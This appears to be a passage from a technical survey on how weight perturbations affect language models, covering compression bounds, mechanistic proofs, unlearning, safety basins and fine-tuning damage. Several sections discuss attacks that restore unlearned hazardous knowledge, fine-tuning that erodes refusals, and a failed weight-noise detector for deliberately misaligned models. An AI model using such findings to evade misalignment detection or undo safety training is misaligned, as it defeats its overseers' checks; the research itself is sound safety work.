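where V is the number of possible tokens, Σ measures how much the loss varies, and c is the length of the description per training token, in units of 1/ln 2 bits. With about 50,000 possible tokens and Σ = 0, the added amount is 2.0 at 4 bits per weight and 0.64 at 1 bit. Uniform guessing gives a loss of 10.8. The new bound beats even an idealised 4-bit model that loses no accuracy from rounding, and it becomes tighter as models grow to billions of weights.

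The guarantee covers the student, with slightly smoothed predictions, but not the teacher or a model trained in the usual way. Producing the compressed file would take impractically long, but the proof needs only the file's length, which Qiu and colleagues can calculate without producing it.

For fine-tuned models, the description only has to cover the change to the weights. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) train a model with ordinary LoRA. They then train a second model to imitate it using TinyLoRA, and round the few resulting numbers. The compressed updates keep 84–97% of the performance of ordinary LoRA and are on average 14,796 times as compressible. Across mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy is 9–51% above that of the base model and within 6–11% of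 the fine-tuned model's measured accuracy.

This guarantee covers expected accuracy over both new prompts from the same source and the model's randomly sampled answers. It requires the training prompts to be independent of the base model. If the base model saw those problems during pretraining, its accuracy on them could be misleadingly high, and the theorem would not apply.

Unused capacity can shorten a description further, because weights that give the same behaviour don't need separate descriptions. In *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models*, Eamaz and Soltanalian (2026) add up the prior probabilities of all versions of a model that have the same loss on every input. If two of three equally likely versions behave alike, describing their shared behaviour takes 0.58 bits, compared with 1.58 bits for specifying one version. On six runs of small four-layer language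 models, this method lowered the guaranteed loss by 0.014 to 0.031 bits per token, to between 0.60 and 0.66.

### Proofs that use a model's mechanism

Some proofs work directly from the weights, without statistical sampling. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studied 151 small transformers trained to return the largest of several numbers. Each model has one attention head and no feedforward layer. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies the numbers it attends to.

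If a model is trained to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, running it on all 16.8 million possible inputs proves its exact accuracy, but the work grows exponentially with the length of the input. A shorter proof uses the model's mechanism. It checks how much more the attention head attends to the largest number than to smaller ones, then checks that the copied number still gets the highest output score under the worst possible mixture of the others. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies. Shorter proofs usually guaranteed a lower accuracy, and proofs based on a more faithful account of the mechanism guaranteed a higher one.

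Leftover noise in the weight matrices limited how tight a bound the short proofs could give. The attention scores come from a product of several matrices. The main component of this product ranks the numbers by size, and the remainder has no pattern that a proof can use. Multiplying the matrices out gives the remainder exactly but makes the proof longer. A shorter proof bounds the leftover part of each matrix by its norm and multiplies these norms, which overstates the total for the same reason that other norm products do.

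Rare inputs cause a separate difficulty. If the input contains a single 63 and many 62s, the head may attend to the 63 more than to any one 62, but the 62s together can still outweigh it. A proof that covers every input must allow for this failure. A proof can instead show that the model is right on a *typical set* of inputs and bound the probability of the rest.

For the task of finding the largest number, the model gives a particular wrong answer only if a sum of contributions, one from each input number, is above zero. If the inputs are independent, a *Chernoff bound* limits the probability of this by multiplying one average per input. For example, suppose each number contributes +1 with probability 0.1 and −1 otherwise. The bound for n numbers is then 0.6ⁿ, which is 0.006 for 10 numbers and about 10⁻²² for 100. Adding the bounds for all the wrong answers limits the total probability of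 error, which guarantees a minimum accuracy. The method works best on long inputs, which are too numerous to check one by one.

Both kinds of proof apply to the trained model itself, without noise or a sample of test data. The typical-set proof guarantees accuracy on random inputs but not on inputs that someone chooses. Neither proof covers changes to the weights, although it can be repeated after each change.

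### Chosen changes to the output layer

Eamaz and Soltanalian's guarantee also covers deliberately chosen weight changes, as long as they stay within a declared list. It applies to the unembedding matrix, which they call the output head. No later layer can amplify an error there, so the effects of separate changes on a logit add up. For each listed weight, they multiply the largest allowed change by the largest input the weight receives. They then add the products for the winning token and a competing token. If this total is below the margin between the two tokens for every competing token, no combination of the listed changes can alter the answer.

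Suppose the margin is 1 and the list contains ten weights of size 0.01, whose inputs never exceed 2. Reversing the sign of one weight moves a logit by at most 0.04, so reversing all ten moves the margin by at most 0.4. Because this total is less than 1, none of the 1,024 combinations of sign changes can change the prediction, and they don't need to be checked separately.

For a version of GPT-2 whose output head has only two possible weight values, the method certified 50,623 weights on 23,735 texts. Changing the signs of any combination of these weights does not change any prediction on those texts. The weights have to be chosen carefully, because a limit on only the number of changed weights would also allow changes to the most sensitive ones.

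For new texts, the guarantee is statistical. For OLMoE-1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model, the list contains 27,550 of the roughly 100 million weights in the output head. Eamaz and Soltanalian tested 8,192 new texts with the model's stored keys and values rounded to 8 bits. On four of them, their check could not rule out that some allowed combination would change a prediction. This result puts an upper limit of 0.217% on the probability that a new text has a prediction that some allowed combination would change. For SmolLM2-1.7B, with 21,874 listed weights and longer texts, the limit is 0.121%.

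These limits cover the worst combination on the list, so they hold even if an attacker picks the changes after seeing the text. They do not cover larger changes, other weights or other layers. A similar certificate for an earlier layer would again need a limit on how much the later layers amplify the error.

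## Tests of whether measured sensitivity predicts real damage

A sensitivity score is useful if it predicts something harder to observe, such as the harm from a later round of training, better than a simpler number does. Some scores do badly in such comparisons. The local learning coefficient tracked how far models could be compressed, but so does the number of training steps. In quantization, a fixed rule for each type of matrix did better than a Hessian score.

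### Small changes before further training

In pretraining experiments by Liu and colleagues, a weight change of 10^-5 (relative to the norm of the weights) altered 35.7% of top predictions after 200 more training steps. The same change also altered 16.2% of the answers on three full benchmarks.

Further training causes most of the difference between the changed and unchanged copies. A changed weight changes the next gradient, which in turn changes the running averages of gradients and squared gradients that the Adam optimiser uses to compute its updates. If the difference doubled every 20 steps, it would be 1,024 times as large after 200 steps. The Jacobian of the model at the starting checkpoint does not account for this growth.

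The growth eventually levels off. On average, weight perturbations of 10^-6 and 10^-4 led to similar differences in the weights after 200 steps. This result doesn't fit a Lipschitz-style ratio of output change to weight change, because the ratio would be about 100 times larger for the smaller perturbation.

Liu and colleagues designed a score to find the checkpoints where small differences grow most:

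1. Draw a random direction of weight change and leave the optimiser's memory as it is.
2. Use the Hessian to calculate how the change affects the gradient, the memory and the next update.
3. Measure the resulting difference by combining the relative change in the weights, the relative change in the update, and the fractional change in Adam's step scaling.
4. Rescale the difference to its original size and repeat. After three rounds, the score is the logarithm of the growth in the last round, divided by three.

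The score was highest at step 2,000 (1.116) and lowest at step 4,000 (0.163), which correspond to growth by factors of about 28 and 1.6 in the last round. The real continuations matched this ranking. After a 10^-5 weight change and 200 more steps, the two copies' updates differed by 96% of an update's length for the step-2,000 checkpoint and 4% for the step-4,000 checkpoint. After 1,000 steps, the copies differed on about 27% of top predictions for the step-2,000 checkpoint and 1–1.5% for the step-4,000 checkpoint.

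However, the learning rate predicted the outcome better than the score did. The table gives the correlations across ten checkpoints of one training run.

| Measured at the checkpoint | Final difference in updates | Rate of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.984 | 0.872 |
| Length of the update | 0.979 | 0.892 |
| Sensitivity score | 0.640 | 0.731 |
| Curvature estimate | 0.216 | 0.182 |
| Length of the gradient | −0.229 | −0.177 |

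The learning rate falls through most of the run, and larger steps let a difference grow more. To test whether the score improves predictions based on simpler measurements, Liu and colleagues combined it with six of them, including the learning rate, and predicted the results of a held-out training run. Adding the score reduced the error by 6.3% for changed tokens and 4.0% for the final difference in updates, but raised it by 4.1% for early growth and 3.4% for the difference in weights. With only three runs, none of these changes is statistically reliable.

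They also compared ten pairs of checkpoints with the same training step and nearly the same learning rate and validation loss. The checkpoint with the higher score typically had a slightly larger difference in updates but slightly fewer changed tokens.

The score was a little more useful for deciding when to stabilise training. Liu and colleagues slowed and damped the optimiser during the intervals with the highest scores, which reduced the share of changed top predictions from 35.7% to 0.83%. The same amount of damping timed by gradient length reduced it to 0.76%. Timing by the score preserved 88.3% of generated texts word for word, compared with about 80.5% when timing by gradient length. Both schedules raised validation loss by 0.11, so most of the benefit and the increase in loss came from the damping rather than its timing.

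### Distance and direction in unlearning

Unlearning methods change a model's weights to remove particular knowledge, but a little further training often restores it. Earlier work suggested that the knowledge is harder to restore when unlearning moves the weights farther. *Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea by adding random noise to the feedforward weights of Qwen2.5-14B.

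The noise moved the weights by 404, about as far as the researchers' own unlearning method, which moved them by 443 by setting selected feedforward weights to zero. The table compares both with RMU, an established unlearning method. The hazard test consists of four-choice questions about cyberattacks, and the further training used only text unrelated to them.

| Version | Distance | Hazard test | Hazard test after further training | General knowledge |
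|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | – | 58.3% | 58.1% | 78.8% |
| RMU | 26 | 47.9% | 55.2% | 78.2% |
| Random noise | 404 | 56.2% | 53.5% | 74.0% |
| Pruning | 443 | 42.9% | 41.7% | 66.8% |

The noise removed almost none of the hazardous knowledge, so further training had little to restore. The noisy model would look about as robust as the pruned one in a test based only on distance or only on how much knowledge returns.

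Chen, Hsieh and colleagues therefore propose a score that depends on which weights change. For each weight w, they calculate two measures of importance, |w| × f/r and |w| × r/f, where f is the typical size of the weight's input on the text to forget and r is its typical size on the text to retain. The score is the cosine similarity between the squared weight changes and the first measure, minus their cosine similarity with the second.

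Suppose two weights both equal 1, and f/r is 2 for the first and 0.5 for the second. The two measures are then (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2). Changing only the first weight, which matters more for the text to forget, gives a score of 0.97 − 0.24 = 0.73. Noise that changes both weights equally gives 0.86 − 0.86 = 0.

The score should predict robustness because a weight's gradient is proportional to its input. If the retained text never activates an input, training on that text cannot move the weights attached to that input back. This protection weakens if the attacker also has the forgotten text.

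The researchers applied that stronger attack to 30 unlearned versions of two Llama models and measured how much more of the forgotten text they could extract afterward. The rank correlation with this increase was −0.78 for the score and −0.36 for distance, where a more negative value means a better prediction. Without their own pruning method, they report −0.74 and −0.10.

The paper's table of individual models does not fully support these figures. Correlations recalculated from the table without the pruning method match the reported values for distance. For the score, they are only about −0.3 for each model size, whereas the paper reports −0.85 and −0.71. Rounding in the table is too small to explain the difference. The score also does not show whether a model has unlearned anything. In the Qwen experiment, random noise scored higher than RMU (0.39 against 0.19, with scores multiplied by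 100), although RMU removed more knowledge. The pruned model scored 9.20 on the same scale.

Comparisons between edits of the same size are better evidence that direction matters. Two pruning methods moved a Llama model's weights by similar distances, 120 and 123. After the attack, extraction of the forgotten text rose by 0.144 for one and 0.049 for the other, on a scale from 0 to 1. The model with the smaller rise was also worse at other tasks, scoring 0.366 against 0.499. But when the researchers matched their method and RMU on performance at other tasks, RMU allowed 1.9 to 4.9 times as much recovery.

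### Detecting misaligned models and unusual inputs

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tested whether weight sensitivity can reveal a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues goals its developers don't want. The researchers thought weight noise might disrupt strategic reasoning more than ordinary behaviour. They measured *local volume*, the size of the region around the trained weights in which the model behaves almost the same. To estimate it, they drew 25 random directions and measured how far the weights could move along each before the KL divergence reached a small target, such as 0.01.

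They compared this with the best method from POSER, a benchmark of deliberately misaligned models. That method adds noise to a model's activations instead of its weights. Under large activation noise, the misaligned models' outputs changed more than those of the aligned models. Under weight noise, the misaligned models' outputs changed slightly less on average, and local volume separated the two groups poorly whether the researchers took a larger or a smaller volume as the sign of misalignment. Restricting the weight noise to the layer where POSER adds its noise did not improve the separation.

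The size of the noise may explain part of the contrast. The activation method separated the models only at the upper end of its range, while the weight noise was just large enough to produce a small KL divergence. Larger weight noise might have given a different result.

EleutherAI also tried to detect anomalous inputs by calculating a local volume for each one. Detectors were scored by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random anomalous input above a random normal one, so guessing gives 0.5. Treating a small volume as a sign of an anomaly gave 0.380. Reversing the rule would give 0.620, which is below nine of the ten alternatives in the comparison. A more elaborate version, which compared each input's distances along fixed directions with those of trusted inputs, gave 0.572. The best detector used the model's activations and reached 0.762. The scores for the small-volume rule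 and its reverse are averages over eight datasets, and the others are averages over ten.

After these results, EleutherAI stopped developing local volume as a detector. The researchers argue that individual weights have no clear meaning, and they now study how behaviour responds to changes in the training data. The tests used random directions, so they do not rule out a detector that searches for the few directions that affect a hidden behaviour.

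### Safety basins

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, introduced the term *safety basin* for the region around a model's weights in which it keeps refusing harmful requests. They drew a random direction and scaled it in each layer to the Frobenius norm of that layer's weights. They moved the weights along it by up to half that norm either way, in 20 steps, and tested 80 harmful requests at each step. Four chat models with 7 to 8 billion weights kept refusing after small moves but abruptly stopped after larger ones.

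Scores on general-knowledge questions declined gradually from the starting point, so the researchers concluded that basins are specific to safety. The later basin study by Chen, Wei and colleagues also found flat regions for general knowledge and mathematics. The spacing of the tests may explain part of the disagreement, since a step of about 5% of a layer's norm can miss a narrow flat region.

Peng and colleagues also proposed a score called VISAGE. It averages, over the sampled points, the percentage of harmful requests that the model does not answer, leaving out points where it answers every request. Because of this exclusion, the score measures how deep the basin is rather than how wide. A model that refuses every harmful request up to a 10% perturbation and answers every one beyond it scores 100, and so does a model that switches at 40%.

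"Navigating the Safety Landscape" claims that VISAGE predicts how much safety a model loses in fine-tuning, but the evidence comes from two models. The table shows the share of 520 harmful requests that each model answered before and after fine-tuning on harmful examples.

| Model | VISAGE | Before | After 10 examples | After 50 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 85.3 | 0.2% | 85.2% | 90.2% | 95.4% |
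| Vicuna-7B | 73.3 | 2.5% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 96.7% |

VISAGE ranks Vicuna and Llama-2 correctly, but a random guess would do so half the time. The share of harmful requests each model answered before fine-tuning gives the same ranking, and measuring it requires no weight noise. Llama-3-8B would have been a better test because the two measures rank it differently relative to Llama-2. It has a higher VISAGE score but answered slightly more harmful requests before fine-tuning (0.38% against 0.19%). The VISAGE scores are also uncertain, since another table in the paper gives Vicuna 77.4, which makes its gap to Llama-2 a third smaller.

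Later papers use VISAGE to compare training methods. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports a score of 56.1 for its own method on Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 32.1, 28.8 and 21.1 for three others. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) tracks the fall in the score during training, using 100 random directions instead of the original three. Both papers use the score as the outcome measure, so their comparisons don't show that a model with a higher score would lose less safety in later fine-tuning.

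### Why fine-tuning can do more damage than noise

Peng and colleagues point out that a random direction is almost perpendicular to the fine-tuning path, so they had to plot safety along the line from the original model to the fine-tuned one to show how fine-tuning leaves the safety basin. *AsFT* (2025) nevertheless formally defines the basin by two random directions, so its definition does not bound the harm along a fine-tuning path.

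*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) explains how training on harmless data can still move a model's weights along the directions that matter for safety. A fine-tuning update for an unrelated task may start out almost perpendicular to those directions, as random noise does.

As the weights move, however, the curvature of the fine-tuning loss can turn the gradient towards the sensitive directions. If the gradient's component along them grows in proportion to the training time t, the distance moved along them grows as t². The harm grows as the square of this distance, or t⁴, so doubling the training time multiplies it by 16. The proof applies to early training and requires the curvature to link the new task to the sensitive directions. It also idealises the original model as optimal for the safety behaviour.

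This link depends on the fine-tuning data, so tests with random noise alone cannot detect it. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) proposes scoring each training example by how far it moves the weights in a dangerous direction minus how far it moves them in a safe one.

*Local Edits, Global Spillover* (Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues) proves a lower limit on *spillover*, the change that fine-tuning causes on data it was not meant to affect. For example, suppose a linear model has two weights, and its output is the sum of each input times its weight. To raise the output for the input (1, 0) by 1, gradient descent adds (1, 0) to the weights, which is the smallest change that works. This leaves the output for (0, 1) unchanged but raises the output for (3, 4) by 3, even though (3, 4) is farther from (1, 0).

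Adding (1, −0.75) instead would make the same edit and leave the output for (3, 4) unchanged, though it would change the output for (0, 1). This weight change is 25% longer, so keeping the weight change small can rule out an edit that has less effect on the other inputs we care about.

For a general network, Awasthi and colleagues replace the inputs with the gradients of the outputs with respect to the weights. They consider all weight changes of length 1 that are combinations of the fine-tuning examples' gradients. For each, they calculate the average squared change in output on the other data, to first order, and call the square root of the smallest value the *tangent-space overlap*, γ. They prove that

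spillover ≥ c × (γ × r / s)²,

where r is the size of the required edit, s is the largest singular value of the Jacobian on the fine-tuning examples, and c is a constant. The theorem applies to squared-error training that moves the weights only slightly. It becomes weaker with more examples, because the smallest value is then taken over more directions.

One test used small models, including one with a single attention layer. Each model was trained on two groups of data, then retrained on a few examples from one group with their labels changed. The effect on the other group grew with the number of directions that the groups' inputs shared. Penalizing weight movement greatly reduced it, but the effect on the other group remained large when the groups overlapped strongly.

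Distance between inputs predicted spillover poorly, since spillover grew as the other group moved farther away. This test is less convincing than the one with the penalty because the researchers created distance by spreading out the group's inputs, and larger inputs automatically give larger output changes in a linear model. They did not test language models, and they say real fine-tuning needs more detailed study.

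### A bound whose constants nobody measured

Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, reduced the share of unsafe responses from VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, from 15.4% to 9.9%. Their method tries random weight changes and moves the weights towards those that give safer and more helpful answers. At every step it also pulls the weights slightly back towards their starting point. For the version they tested, after 150 steps, their analysis gives

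change in unsafe rate ≤ L × (distance moved) ≤ L × 0.053 × Γ.

L is a Lipschitz constant of the unsafe rate with respect to the weights, and Γ is the maximum length of any update direction. Latif and colleagues estimated neither and state that the bound is not a safety certificate. They also could not measure how far the weights had moved, because the released files did not include the trained weights.

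Γ can be roughly estimated from the description of the method. Each update direction is the average of 30 random vectors, one for each trial model, each multiplied by a standardised score. For a model with 3.09 billion weights, the length of this direction should be about √(3.09 billion / 30), or 10,000. The formula then limits the distance the weights move to about 540. To guarantee that the unsafe rate changes by less than 10 percentage points, L would have to be below about 0.0002. If the model always picks its most likely token, there may be no finite L, because an arbitrarily small weight change can switch a token when two logits are tied.

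The bound also doesn't predict which version of the method changes the model more. Removing the pull towards the starting point raises 0.053 to 0.075, so the pull tightens the bound by 29%. Yet the model changed more with the pull, with its unsafe rate falling by 5.5 points, compared with 1.7 points without it. This doesn't contradict the bound, which limits improvement as well as harm.

### What to report with a sensitivity measurement

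Two sensitivity figures are comparable only if they describe the same kind of test. A useful report would state:

- **Perturbation type.** Name the kind of change, the weights it affects, and whether training continues afterwards. Liu and colleagues' 35.7% includes 200 steps of training, while VISAGE measures the model immediately after the change.
- **Normalisation.** Give the size of the change relative to the norm of each layer, as well as its absolute size. One step in Peng and colleagues' tests is about 5% of a layer's norm, 5,000 times the relative perturbation in the pretraining study. A range chosen separately for each model, as in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, also makes scores from different models harder to compare.
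- **Data.** Describe the inputs, including any system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a user's request). Removing it lowered the VISAGE score of one Mistral-7B model from 74.1 to 20.8. The choice of requests matters too, because some prompts that defeated Llama-2's safety training stopped working after a slight weight change.
- **Output score.** Explain how the test counts damage. Peng and colleagues detected refusals by keywords, and when the base version of Llama-2 repeated its safety instructions, the test counted this as a refusal.
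- **Number of directions.** Give the worst result as well as the average. If three random directions all leave a model safe, up to 63% of directions could still be harmful at 95% confidence. With 100 safe directions, the limit is 3%.
- **Who chooses the change.** If an attacker could choose it, report the most harmful change that a search found and how much computation the search used. For a proved bound, say how each constant was obtained and over what region of weights it holds.

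If the report presents the measurement as a prediction, it should also compare the measurement with simple alternatives, using models that were not used to design the measurement. The learning rate, the distance the weights moved and the model's score before the change are all easy to obtain.
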